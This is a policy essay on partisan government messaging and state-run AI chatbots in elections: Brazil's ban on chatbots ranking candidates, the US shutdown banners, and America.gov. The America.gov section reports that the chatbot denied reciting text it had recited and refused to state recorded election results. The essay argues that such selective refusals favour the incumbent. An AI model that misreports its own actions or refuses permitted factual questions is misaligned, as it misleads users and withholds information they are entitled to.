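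Nothing in the wording exempts a public body that offers a chatbot, though the court plainly had commercial services in mind. Responsibility is less obvious when a ministry builds its assistant on a company's model. In July the court ordered providers, including those of generative AI and chatbots, to file compliance plans under TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026). OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers ChatGPT but excludes applications that others build with its programming interface. OpenAI argues that it does not control what developers add or change in those applications, so the developers and owners carry the obligations. If the court accepts this, a ministry with such an assistant would be responsible for its own compliance and could not cite OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT.

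### How the rule worked in 2026

The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) tested seven chatbots in March, before the resolution, and again in May. It opened a new free account on each service and asked each question in a fresh conversation so earlier exchanges would not affect the answers. The questions included whom to vote for, who would be the best president for health or crime, and who would be the best governor in each of five states. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) reports that the average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66 per cent before the ban to 78 per cent after it.

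The test shows that the ban had not stopped the practice after two months, but it doesn't show that the ban backfired. The overall rise came from Meta AI, which went from 0 to 100 per cent, while the average for the other six fell slightly, from 77 to 74. Among those six, Claude rose from 17 to 55 per cent and DeepSeek dropped from 73 to 36. Each chatbot's figure rests on about a dozen answers, so one answer moves it by eight or nine points.

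Much also depends on what counts as ranking. With no settled case law to follow, ITS Rio treated any ordering of candidates as a ranking, whatever the criterion. In one answer, Claude declined to name the best candidate and then described the field according to recent polls. ITS Rio counted this as a ranking, though a newspaper reader might call it a summary of the race.

A later round in July covered governors' races nationwide. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) puts the result at 90 per cent of answers, and at 81 per cent for questions about the presidency. By then the definition explicitly included answers that mentioned only a few candidates without a reason for choosing them.

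Other tests found clearer breaches. Ekō, a group that campaigns for corporate accountability, invented three voters with different politics and put the same 25 questions to four chatbots. In most cases the chatbots recommended a vote that matched the voter's profile, according to Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026). Grok suggested the right-wing candidate Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative voter and President Lula to the progressive one, which is voting advice under any definition of ranking.

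The court's own disinformation unit was more satisfied, telling electoral prosecutors on 2 September that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to suggest candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). Prosecutors had been asking about the court's meetings with AI companies, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026). Three weeks later, Panho's *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (2026) reported that a study of 18,360 chatbot answers had found that the tools did suggest candidates.

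Two days before the first round on 4 October, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) described a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute. The chatbots avoided recommending a vote, but they named Lula first in 98.7 per cent of the answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro. Caparroz rightly cautions against reading this as a political preference, since any list must put someone first. But the resolution also forbids "prioritising" candidates, and it does not specify an acceptable order. A state assistant could follow the order on the official list of candidates, or shuffle the names for each user.

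These tests measured compliance, not whether an answer changed anyone's vote, and the results are fairly discouraging. Outright endorsements seem to have been much rarer than orderings and hints, at least when users gave no political profile, but the resolution bans all three.

### The useful answers a ban also blocks

Erikson (2026) argues in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that Brazil's ban goes too far. Party platforms are hard to understand for people who know little about politics, and the older online tools that match voters to parties mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot can start from what a person cares about and already knows. Before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5 per cent of voters had used one to help them decide. Erikson would keep such advice available and require companies to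 have election policies, disclose political advertising and undergo independent audits.

Erikson also reports the best evidence for the other side. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of 15 parties far too often, and it warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice. Audits would expose that kind of error, but possibly only after people had voted based on the faulty advice.

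The case for letting a state assistant give voting advice is weak. A government that may not print "vote for us" on a leaflet should not run a machine that recommends parties, even if its recommendations are well balanced. Answers that fall short of advice are a harder case. If the tenant asks, before signing a lease, whether the housing benefit will survive the election, an accurate reply has to mention that the Civic Party's tax credit would pay €30 a month less. That could turn the tenant against the party, and the Brazilian text forbids disfavouring a party even indirectly. A cautious operator would make the assistant refuse, and the tenant would sign the lease knowing less. Because the ban also covers commercial chatbots, the tenant could not properly get the comparison from them either.

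### When does a chatbot publish?

A date-based rule needs a moment of publication. A leaflet is published the day it goes out, but several moments could count as publication for a state assistant, and they lead to very different results.

One possible publication date is the day the ministry launched the service. If everything the assistant later writes counts as part of that publication, a ministry could launch it a day before the pre-election period and let it argue for the government's policies until the polls close. This would resemble the 2016 leaflet, except that the text would change to suit each reader. Some existing law weighs against this reading. Brazil's electoral court has held that institutional advertising left on display during the three months breaks the rule even if officials authorised it earlier. Britain's section 125 defines publishing as making material available to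 the public "in whatever form and by whatever means", which could mean that publication continues for as long as a page stays online.

Alternatively, each answer could count as a new publication. This fits the facts better, because the text did not exist until the tenant asked for it. OpenAI also acknowledges in its plan for the Brazilian court that identical requests can yield different results. But a rule against new publications would then stop the assistant from answering any questions for weeks, including those about payment dates and application forms. A government would have to exempt service information, and someone would have to check that each answer fell within the exemption.

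The remaining option is to look at changes to the system. If officials rewrite the system prompt during the pre-election period so that the assistant mentions the government's record, the rule should treat this as a new leaflet, because it is very much like issuing one. Adding a page to the documents the assistant retrieves is similar, although officials should still be able to correct a wrong payment rate.

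An update to the underlying model is harder to classify, because the ministry may not have asked for it and may not know what it changed. In March 2026 Meta AI systematically blocked electoral questions. Meta moved it to a new family of models in April, and in May it ranked candidates in every answer that ITS Rio analysed. ITS Rio says the update may have caused the change. If a state assistant changed in that way three weeks before an election, voters would get different answers from their government even though no official had written or approved a new message. Treating the update as a publication would at least require the ministry to test the new model before voters used it. A stricter rule would freeze the system for the whole period, but that would delay repairs.

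## What happened when governments were accused of campaigning

A rule against government campaigning depends on someone enforcing it. Enforcement should be easiest when a message is public, because nobody has to argue about what it contained. The largest recent test was in the United States, where federal agencies blamed the Democratic Party for the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025.

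### The shutdown messages

According to OPB's *Trump administration uses taxpayer dollars to blame Democrats for government shutdown* (2025), the Department of Housing and Urban Development put up the first banner, a bright red notice on its website, on 30 September, the day before the shutdown began. By the next morning it read "The Radical Left in Congress shut down the government." The Justice Department also added a banner. The Small Business Administration told workers to set an automatic email reply blaming Senate Democrats, Cronkite News (2025) reported.

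Many of these messages also contained service information. *Congressional Investigation of Potential Violations of the Anti-Deficiency Act* (2025), a letter from the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), quotes a notice on the Small Business Administration's website. According to an estimate in the notice, each day of the shutdown kept 320 small businesses from $170 million in guaranteed funding. A business owner waiting for a loan would want to know that, but in the same sentence the agency blamed the delay on Senate Democrats.

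The administration defended the banners as information. Housing Secretary Scott Turner wrote that his department's banner was about "informing the American people of the consequences of the Radical Left's shutdown" (Washington Times, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats* noted that none of the website messages directly mentioned elections. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, another watchdog group, replied that blaming only Democrats was itself electioneering. The Examiner's point was stronger under the Hatch Act, because the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) had cleared Cardona's 2024 email partly because it didn't mention candidates, elections or voting.

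Critics could easily gather evidence. On 1 October a banner on the Agriculture Department's website said the site would not be updated during the shutdown. By early November the department had updated it to say that Senate Democrats had voted 14 times against reopening the government. CREW compared dated copies from a public web archive and asked which legal exception had allowed the department to do this work without funding.

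### Complaints to a closed office

Garcia (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, complained to OSC on 2 October, and Public Citizen filed 11 complaints that week. But the shutdown that prompted the messages had sent home OSC's Hatch Act unit, as Cronkite News learned from an automatic reply when it emailed the unit. The shutdown had also closed the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears OSC's cases against employees.

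The office would have had limited power even if it had been open. According to Government Executive, the penalties for breaking the Hatch Act include dismissal, demotion, suspension, a ban from government work for up to five years and a fine of up to $1,000. They all apply to individual employees, and none requires a banner to be taken down.

The most senior officials are also the hardest to punish. Under the policy in the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025), OSC reports violations to the president, not the board, when they are committed by commissioned White House staff or Senate-confirmed appointees such as cabinet secretaries. The board could therefore punish a web editor who posted a partisan banner for partisan reasons, but not the secretary who ordered it.

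OSC was not clearly independent of the agencies under complaint either. According to FedManager's *Hatch Act Cases Against Former Feds Resume*, President Trump had dismissed the previous special counsel soon after taking office, and the acting head, Jamieson Greer, was also the U.S. Trade Representative.

The Hatch Act punishes individuals, so it does little about a banner whose author is unknown. When Democracy Forward's *Potential violations of the Hatch Act* (2025) reached OSC in late December, the legal group still could not tell who was responsible for the messages at agencies other than the Education Department.

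### The Education Department ruling

The American Federation of Government Employees, a union that represents more than 2,000 Education Department staff, including non-members, sued on 3 October without waiting for OSC to act. The lawsuit concerned out-of-office emails that the department had rewritten to blame Democratic senators.

The facts were unusually clear in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The opinion draws on signed statements from employees and from Chase Forrester, the department's deputy chief of staff for operations. Forrester confirmed replacing the messages across the whole system without involving the employees. One employee who still had access to their account changed the message back, but received the partisan text when they emailed their work address from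 a private account.

The first version of the message began "Thank you for contacting me." After the union threatened to seek an emergency order, the department rewrote the message in the third person, referring to "the Department employee you have contacted", but kept the sentence blaming Democratic senators.

The government argued that the dispute belonged before OSC and the other bodies that handle federal employment cases. Judge Christopher Cooper replied that those bodies were closed and would not reopen until the shutdown ended, when the harm would also be over. The closure that stalled the Hatch Act complaints therefore helped the union get into court. Cooper acknowledged that at another time the employees might have had to go through those bodies first.

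The government also argued that the message was its own speech and that setting an out-of-office reply was part of an employee's job. Cooper rejected both arguments. The email carried the employee's name and address, people usually write their own out-of-office replies, and employees without access to their accounts couldn't disown the text. Their jobs also didn't include telling the public which party had caused the shutdown. Cooper weighed the employees' interest in staying silent against the department's interest in the message, and found the department's side of the scale "entirely empty".

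The judge ruled for the union on 7 November, 35 days after it sued. Schultz (2025), in *Judge Tells Ed. Dept. to Remove Language Blaming Democrats From Staff Emails*, reports that the Education Department had two business days to certify that it had complied. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education* shows a notice from the department on 12 November, the day the shutdown ended. This was very fast for litigation, but the ruling spared the public only a few days of partisan emails.

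The ruling protected employees who had not agreed to speak, but it did not give the emails' recipients a right to neutral information. In a footnote, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that an IT worker told by an agency to post a banner about a "Radical Left Democrat shutdown" would probably have no claim, because visitors to the website would not think the worker had written it. Judge Cooper quoted banners from seven agencies, but the union had not asked him to remove them and his order did not affect them.

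A state assistant is much more like the banner than the email, because its answers carry the ministry's name and a partisan answer would not be attributed to any employee. The ruling would matter if a department sent AI-written replies from caseworkers' own addresses before the caseworkers could read them. Those caseworkers could make almost the same argument as the union.

### A warning after almost a year

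The Hatch Act complaints took far longer. According to CREW's *OSC must resolve pending Hatch Act complaints*, six of the group's complaints against senior officials were still open in August 2026, five of them after more than ten months. On 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, Newhouse's *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts* (2026) reported that OSC would not seek discipline over the shutdown banners and emails but had warned agencies against "derogatory" messaging.

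The outcome is consistent with OSC's decision on Cardona's email, since the shutdown messages also named a party in a policy dispute, this time over a funding bill. But a decision not to discipline anyone falls short of a finding that the messages were lawful, and the warning suggests OSC disapproved of at least some of the language.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) was willing to seek punishment in other cases. A month earlier, it had sought discipline against two employees, and Special Counsel Charles Baldis had called the rule against running for partisan office "black letter law". Those cases involved named employees and clear violations, whereas it was disputed whether the shutdown banners broke the rules, and at most agencies their author was unknown.

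A warning against derogatory language is almost useless to anyone running a state assistant, because a language model can change "the Radical Left" to "the opposition in the Senate" and keep the accusation. The electoral answer to the tenant contains no insults. It mentions the Civic Party's vote, its promise and the election date, and a reader checking only for abuse would approve it.

The lack of penalties may also affect what agencies do next. Kedric Payne, an ethics lawyer who helped represent the Education Department employees, warned in an interview reproduced in Tully Legal's *In The News* that the shutdown messages "could have been a test run" for the election year.

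### The airport videos

In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent airports a video in which Secretary Kristi Noem told travellers that Democrats in Congress were refusing to fund the government and that this was affecting the department's operations. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) and the watchdog group Common Cause (2025) asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate.

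The complainants made two main arguments. Common Cause argued that the video was purely partisan, which is hard to show because the video did tell travellers something about the department's operations. The other argument relied on the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money that Congress has not provided, except for narrow purposes such as protecting life and property. This argument is probably better because it requires no proof of a partisan aim, but it would not work against a similar video when the department is funded.

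Funding lapsed again in 2026, and on 13 March the department's airport security agency reportedly sent out a second video, which blamed long waits on "the ongoing Democrat shutdown". Thompson, Thanedar and McIver (2026) asked GAO to add this video to its "ongoing legal review" of the first. GAO does not appear to have decided on either video. Such decisions can take years. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), issued in May, applied a spending restriction from 2022 to the department's short-lived Disinformation Governance Board.

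Airports acted much sooner. Axios' *No fly zone* (2025) reported that several had declined to show Noem's video by 14 October. In The Public's Radio's *Legal experts say Kristi Noem's airport video breaks the law*, a Port of Portland spokesperson said the port believed the Hatch Act clearly prohibited using public assets this way. These refusals were the fastest remedy in the dispute, and they worked because the department needed screens it did not own.

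### Merkel and the Thuringia vote

German and Irish courts can rule against the government itself, without first identifying an employee to punish.

On 5 February 2020 the parliament of Thuringia, a German state, elected Thomas Kemmerich of the liberal FDP as premier with the help of AfD votes. The next day, at a press conference during an official visit to South Africa, Chancellor Angela Merkel called the election "unforgivable" and said the result had to be reversed. The government published her remarks on official websites, and the AfD sued.

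On 15 June 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court held, by five votes to three, that the remarks and their publication had violated the AfD's right to equal opportunities in political competition. Merkel spoke as chancellor and did not make it clear enough that she was commenting as a party politician. The government argued that she had to protect the stability of her coalition and Germany's reputation abroad, but the majority did not think this justified the remarks. Judge Astrid Wallrabenstein dissented, arguing that in a democracy built on parties, people expect members of the government to take political positions.

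The ruling came 28 months after the press conference, too late to change anything in Thuringia. Kemmerich had resigned within days of his election, Bodo Ramelow of the Left Party had replaced him in March 2020, and Merkel had left office in December 2021. The court could still tell future chancellors where the limit was.

### McCrystal and the Irish booklet

In 2012 the Irish government spent about €1.1 million on a booklet, a website and advertisements about a proposed constitutional amendment on children's rights. Mark McCrystal, a Dublin engineer, sued, arguing that they favoured a Yes vote. The High Court rejected his claim, but on 8 November, two days before the vote, the Supreme Court ruled in *McCrystal v. Minister for Children and Youth Affairs* that extensive passages in the booklet and on the website were not fair, equal and impartial. The booklet also misstated the effect of the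 referendum.

McCrystal did not have to prove that ministers meant to mislead anyone, because the judges could compare the booklet's text with the proposal. They declared that the government had acted wrongly, but issued no injunction because they expected the government to stop once it knew their view. By then the booklet had reached homes across the country.

The referendum went ahead and passed by 58 per cent to 42. Joanna Jordan, a voter, then asked the courts to overturn the result, partly because of the unlawful campaign. The Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal in April 2015. It held that a challenger must show a reasonable possibility that the wrongdoing had affected the result as a whole, and Jordan had not done so. The courts had also let the result of the 1995 divorce referendum stand, though it passed by about 9,000 votes out of 1.6 million, a week after the *McKenna* judgment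 against the government's spending. Even a quick and clear ruling for the complainant may therefore leave the result in place.

| Message | What the complainant had to show | When a decision came | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education Department emails | That readers would link the words to employees who had not agreed to them | 35 days after the lawsuit | An order to remove the text from union members' emails |
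| Other agencies' banners and emails | An employee's partisan aim | Almost a year after the first complaint | No discipline, and a warning |
| Airport videos | Purely partisan content, or spending without funds | Review still open in March 2026 | Several airports refused to show the first video |
| Merkel's remarks | An official statement that harmed a party's equal chances | 28 months after the remarks | A declaration that she had violated the AfD's rights |
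| Irish referendum booklet | Public money spent on one-sided material | Two days before the vote | A declaration; the result stood |

The Irish test requires the least evidence, which helps to explain why the court could rule before polling day. But the court still needs a text to judge. McCrystal could show it the booklet that every household had received, while someone challenging a state AI assistant might have only their own conversation with it.

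### Officials who can refuse

A government that wants to campaign usually needs other people to do some of the work, and some of them may refuse a partisan order or tell someone outside. When the White House budget office emailed agency staff about the shutdown, many shared screenshots with journalists. One Education Department employee tried to restore the neutral message, and 18 gave anonymous statements for the union's lawsuit.

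This protection is far from perfect. Employees may fear for their jobs, which is presumably why those 18 stayed anonymous. Officials can also do the campaigning themselves. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes an official who pressed a patient about her vote during a test on Election Day. That conversation was as private as one with a chatbot, but OSC could identify and punish the official.

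The Education Department's emails were a simple form of automated government speech, and they show how automation weakens employees' ability to check partisan messages. If the department had asked each employee to type the sentence about Democratic senators, any of them could have refused. Instead, Forrester made one change to the system. The employees could still sue, but only because their names were on the emails.

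A state assistant removes that last connection. It has no legal right to free speech, no career or reputation to protect, and no protection under whistleblower laws. It cannot refuse on grounds of conscience. Its training may cause it to reject some partisan instructions, but the operator can reword them or switch to another model. If officials add a line to the system prompt telling it to mention the Civic Party's vote whenever someone asks about the housing benefit, perhaps three or four people will ever see that line.

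### Whether records can replace refusals

Software can leave much better evidence than people do. A minister's spoken hint to an official may leave no trace, but a ministry can keep every version of an assistant's system prompt, the date of each change, the name of the person who approved it, and every answer the assistant gives. Records like these would have settled who wrote the messages at each agency, the question on which Democracy Forward failed.

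Complete logs of an AI's instructions and answers would also be an improvement on some investigations of human officials. *OSC Produced No Records Supporting Closure of Hegseth Hatch Act Complaint* (The Steady State, 2026) describes how a group of former national security officials asked OSC for records of why it had closed the group's complaint about the defence secretary's appearance at a campaign rally. OSC had closed the case a day after receiving it, and 99 of the 102 pages it released were the group's own complaint. This is the complainant's account, and OSC may hold other records, but a complete log would leave less room for that doubt.

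Still, a log of the AI's instructions only helps if it is kept and someone outside the ministry can read it, and the ministry accused of campaigning would normally decide both. An employee can contact a journalist on the day a partisan order arrives, while a log stays on a server until someone knows enough to ask for it. The log may also show who added an instruction but not why.

So the number of people who can see the instructions still matters a great deal. Suppose each official who sees an improper change to the system prompt has a one in 20 chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 14 per cent with three officials and about 92 per cent with 50. A ministry could get much of that benefit, while keeping the log, by showing every change to a wide group of career staff and protecting anyone who objects.

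## How a state assistant produces a political answer

An official can deliberately give a state assistant a political lean by adding a line to its system prompt. A lean can also enter the assistant's answers at several other points, sometimes without anyone intending it. A good case to study is America.gov, a chatbot the United States government launched on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections.

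According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, America.gov is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology and manages buildings for other federal agencies. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site. President Trump created the studio a year earlier to improve the usability and look of federal services, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The site uses two commercial models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and draws on about 29,000 government websites. For now it answers questions and links to official pages. From 2027 people should also be able to use it to apply for services such as Medicare and passports.

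| Layer | Who controls it at America.gov | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The two model companies | How the companies' public chatbots behave |
| Post-training | The two model companies | General descriptions of the intended behaviour |
| System prompt | Presumably GSA and the White House team | Nothing directly |
| Retrieved documents | The operator chooses the sites; agencies write the pages | Links to the pages behind an answer, but not the pages left out |
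| Filters and refusals | The operator, and possibly the model companies | The wording of a refusal, but not its trigger |
| User data and memory | The operator, and agencies that hold records | The privacy page and the president's order |
| Logs | The operator | Nothing |

### The model and its instructions

A base model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, so it can pick up the text's slant without anyone intending it. In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' answers to political questions. According to an opinion article in The New Republic, the raters, including Democrats, thought nearly every major model leaned left. Because they rated finished products, the ratings don't show whether the perceived slant came from the base model or from later training, and an answer that people perceive as left-leaning may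 simply be accurate. Still, a government that buys a model may get a slant it did not ask for, even one that favours the opposition.

In post-training, the company shows the model examples of good answers and rewards the kinds of answer it prefers. This is largely where a model learns to follow instructions, present both sides of a dispute or decline a request. The company can deliberately shape how the model discusses politics, or do so by accident through the preferences of the people who rate its answers.

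Control at this stage is imprecise. xAI has repeatedly adjusted Grok to suit the politics of its owner, Musk, yet raters in the same study placed its models second-furthest to the left among those of eight companies. A Washington Post test in June 2026 found that Gemini presented both sides far more often than other chatbots. America.gov might therefore give a different kind of answer to the same question depending on which of its two models handles it.

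The operator can change the system prompt in minutes, and the change reaches every user. The best-known examples involve Grok. The New Republic, drawing on a PolitiFact review, describes an edit that told Grok not to name Musk as a top spreader of misinformation. That edit was narrow and deliberate. In July 2025 xAI rewrote the prompt to make Grok embrace the politically incorrect, and Grok spent much of a day praising Hitler. That result probably went much further than xAI wanted, and a ministry that told its assistant to "be positive about our reforms" could be surprised in the same way.

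When a reporter asked America.gov about its guardrails, it replied that it could not share its "internal instructions" (Lotz, 2026, *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*). *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) reports that the chatbot would recite a rewritten text from the video game Minecraft and then deny having done so. A chatbot's description of its own settings is therefore poor evidence of what they are, and a fuller reply to the reporter would not have been worth much.

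### The documents it reads

A retrieval system usually picks the few pages that look most relevant to the question. On America.gov's first day, this step led the chatbot to contradict the president. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that when the Associated Press asked about climate change, the chatbot cited federal climate-science pages that attribute recent warming largely to human emissions. Trump has called climate change a hoax. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that the chatbot also used official figures to contradict him on grocery prices, farm bankruptcies and the cost of prescription drugs.

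Retrieval can act as a safeguard because government statisticians and scientists wrote many of the pages the assistant retrieves for other purposes. But this safeguard works only while those pages remain available. If an agency deleted its climate pages, the assistant's answer could change even though nobody had modified the assistant.

Official pages can also be political. The menu on the White House website includes "Election Integrity", "SAVE America" and a page about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. It is unclear whether America.gov retrieves any of these. A system that treated every government page as equally reliable could present a political page's claims as official fact, even if no one intended it.

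The order in which a system searches sources also affects its answers. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, TechCrunch observed it looking up Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects such as immigration. A ministry could get a similar result by ranking its own press releases first. A tenant who asked about rents would then get the ministry's summary of the official review without the review's warning.

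### Filters, user data and logs

A filter is a separate check that blocks a question before the model receives it or an answer before the user does. The model may also decline a question because of its post-training or its system prompt, and the user would see much the same message. Filters often block more than intended. One that blocks the word "election" to avoid arguments about candidates will also block a question about how to register to vote in the next election. Suppliers may add their own limits, since many have rules about campaign use.

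User data is the layer that will probably change most. At the launch, Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said that people did not have to log in and that the platform did not track them. But under the executive order Trump signed the same day, America.gov is to authenticate users through Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, according to *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a section-by-section blog post on the order. A month earlier, Vought's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) had told agencies to use Login.gov for nearly all public services that require an account. The White House design team is also helping to revamp Login.gov, though GSA decides which changes to make (Konkel, *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov*, 2026).

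The order promises that America.gov will not create "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people". Bureaucracy Times points out that a system of records is different from an identity service. Agencies could keep their own files while one credential gave access to all of them.

An assistant could personalize a political answer without a central database. When a user signs in, the assistant could fetch their age from one agency and their benefits from another, use both in a reply and then discard them. The order's promise concerns how the government stores information, so it would not clearly prevent this. Nothing suggests that America.gov does this today. The connections are still to come, and the White House budget office has until 28 December to tell agencies how to link their larger online services. Tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies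 are exempt.

The last layer is the log. America.gov's privacy page reportedly contains a promise not to save conversations. This protects people who ask about a disability or an immigration problem, but it also prevents anyone from later counting how many people received a particular answer. GSA could still keep dated copies of its prompts and filter settings, but it has not announced that it does.

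### The first two days

Reporters began testing the chatbot on political questions as soon as it launched. The American accounts and *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, together provide a rough timeline.

| When | Question | Reply | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Fraud in the 2020 election | Official sources do not show widespread fraud that changed the outcome | Weissert |
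| 29 September, starting during Trump's launch speech | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | A refusal to answer "political questions" | Weissert |
| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices since January 2025 | They have not fallen sharply | Legum |
| 29 September, afternoon | The same question | A refusal | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020, the Capitol attack, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refusals | Lotz |
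| 30 September, from Arkansas | Who won in 2020 | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 | Lotz |
| 30 September, late afternoon | The three questions from 9:15 am | Answers similar to those at launch | Lotz |
| 30 September | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No, according to official data | The Straits Times |

The chatbot's refusals were therefore inconsistent. Legum found that by Tuesday evening it was again answering questions like the one about grocery prices, but Lotz got refusals on Wednesday morning. A colleague in Florida also got different responses about the 2020 election depending on how the question was framed.

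Democrats quickly used the early answers. Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". His post shows why an administration might want such answers to stop five weeks before an election. It does not make the answer partisan advocacy, since a party can quote an official statistic without the statistics office having campaigned for that party.

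### What is known and what is inferred

The screenshots show that the chatbot gave different replies at different times, and to different people on the same morning, but not whether anyone ordered a change, who ordered it or which layer was changed.

After CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked about the political answers, the White House said America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable federal information, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). In that statement, the White House neither confirmed nor denied a change to the answers. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the guardrails.

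Some of the coverage overstated the evidence. Raw Story's headline, *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), states as fact that the chatbot was deliberately changed, but the article says only that the administration "appears to have changed" it. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report also blamed the White House, though the report shows only that the answers changed. AFP was more careful, saying it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings.

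Lotz asked outside experts for other explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel agency, gave three:

- A question may sit so close to the boundary of what the model treats as "too political" that it answers or refuses partly by chance.
- Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently.
- The site may reuse a stored reply, which it can do for up to two hours.

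Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an AI evaluation organisation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but added that the guardrails might be pushing answers towards what the president or his party wants.

Chance alone doesn't explain the refusals very well. Lotz asked three questions and an editor in New Jersey asked the same three, and all six were refused. If each question had an even chance of being answered, the probability of six refusals would be 1 in 64. But if the site sent the editor stored copies of earlier replies, there were only three separate refusals, and the probability rises to 1 in 8.

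A change by the operator fits the timing better, since the refusals began within hours of embarrassing answers and covered several subjects. A gradual rollout could explain the inconsistency, because companies often introduce a new setting on some servers before others. Even if the operator did make a change, its motive would be unclear. An engineer might have tightened a filter because reporters were using a benefits guide to argue about politics, then loosened it after finding that it also blocked questions about food prices. The return of the original answers on 30 September makes a settled plan to suppress them less likely, but it would also be consistent with the administration retreating after bad publicity.

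The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported that America.gov's first-day answers generally relied on evidence and government records, even where those contradicted the administration. No larger independent audit seems to have appeared since.

### When a refusal favours the government

For some questions, a refusal is the safest thing a state assistant can write, because it contains no argument for anyone. "Whom should I vote for?", for example, has no official answer, and any recommendation would favour somebody.

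"Who won the 2020 election?" is different because government websites record the result and only one side has a reason to prefer silence. The rule given in America.gov's refusal to Lotz, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results", treats a recorded fact as an opinion.

The question about grocery prices is less dramatic but perhaps more important, since food prices can decide votes. Two days before the launch, Trump repeated the claim that grocery prices had "come way down" since Biden was in office. On Tuesday morning, people could ask America.gov about this claim and learn that official statistics did not support it. That afternoon, it refused to answer. The refusal did not leave the two sides equal, because the president's claim was still circulating. An incumbent has many ways to reach the public, and a state assistant that will not discuss the incumbent's record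 leaves the incumbent's version unchallenged.

There is still a reasonable case for a narrow assistant. A benefits clerk who declined to discuss the 2020 election would be behaving properly. Models make mistakes, and a mistake does more damage when it carries the government's name. It would therefore be fair for an operator to limit its assistant to questions about services.

America.gov did not follow such a rule consistently. On 30 September it refused to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but corrected the claim about inflation under Biden. An honest answer on either topic would have contradicted Trump, so it was also not simply refusing questions whose answers would embarrass the president.

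If an assistant declines to discuss a rise in grocery prices, a useful check is whether it would also have declined to discuss a 10 per cent fall. The operator can defend a rule that excludes the subject altogether, but refusing to discuss only the rise is a form of advocacy. Operators could make this easier to judge by publishing the rule in advance, applying it to equivalent questions about every party and linking to the official record whenever the assistant declines. Outsiders would still need systematic tests to find uneven refusals.

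In the housing example, suppose the assistant has been telling tenants about an official review that found no increase in rents. Three weeks before the election, a second official review finds that landlords have raised rents to capture part of the benefit. The assistant now replies that it does not comment on political matters, but it still tells each tenant how much money they would receive. All its sentences are true and none mentions a party, but tenants hear the good news about the policy and not the bad.

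Most of the legal tests would be hard to apply to a polite refusal, because they cover what a government publishes, and a refusal contains no propaganda. The Californian and Swiss requirements are more promising because they cover omissions, but a court would need to see the assistant's earlier answers.

A consistent rule can still have unequal effects. If an assistant refuses every question about the government's performance, a government with poor results avoids unfavourable answers, while one with good results loses some favourable ones. That may be acceptable in order to keep the state out of the debate about its performance, as long as the government chooses the rule before it knows whether its results will be good or poor.

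### What the rules on "woke AI" require

United States procurement rules already require neutral models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must be nonpartisan, and developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which Trump's party opposes.

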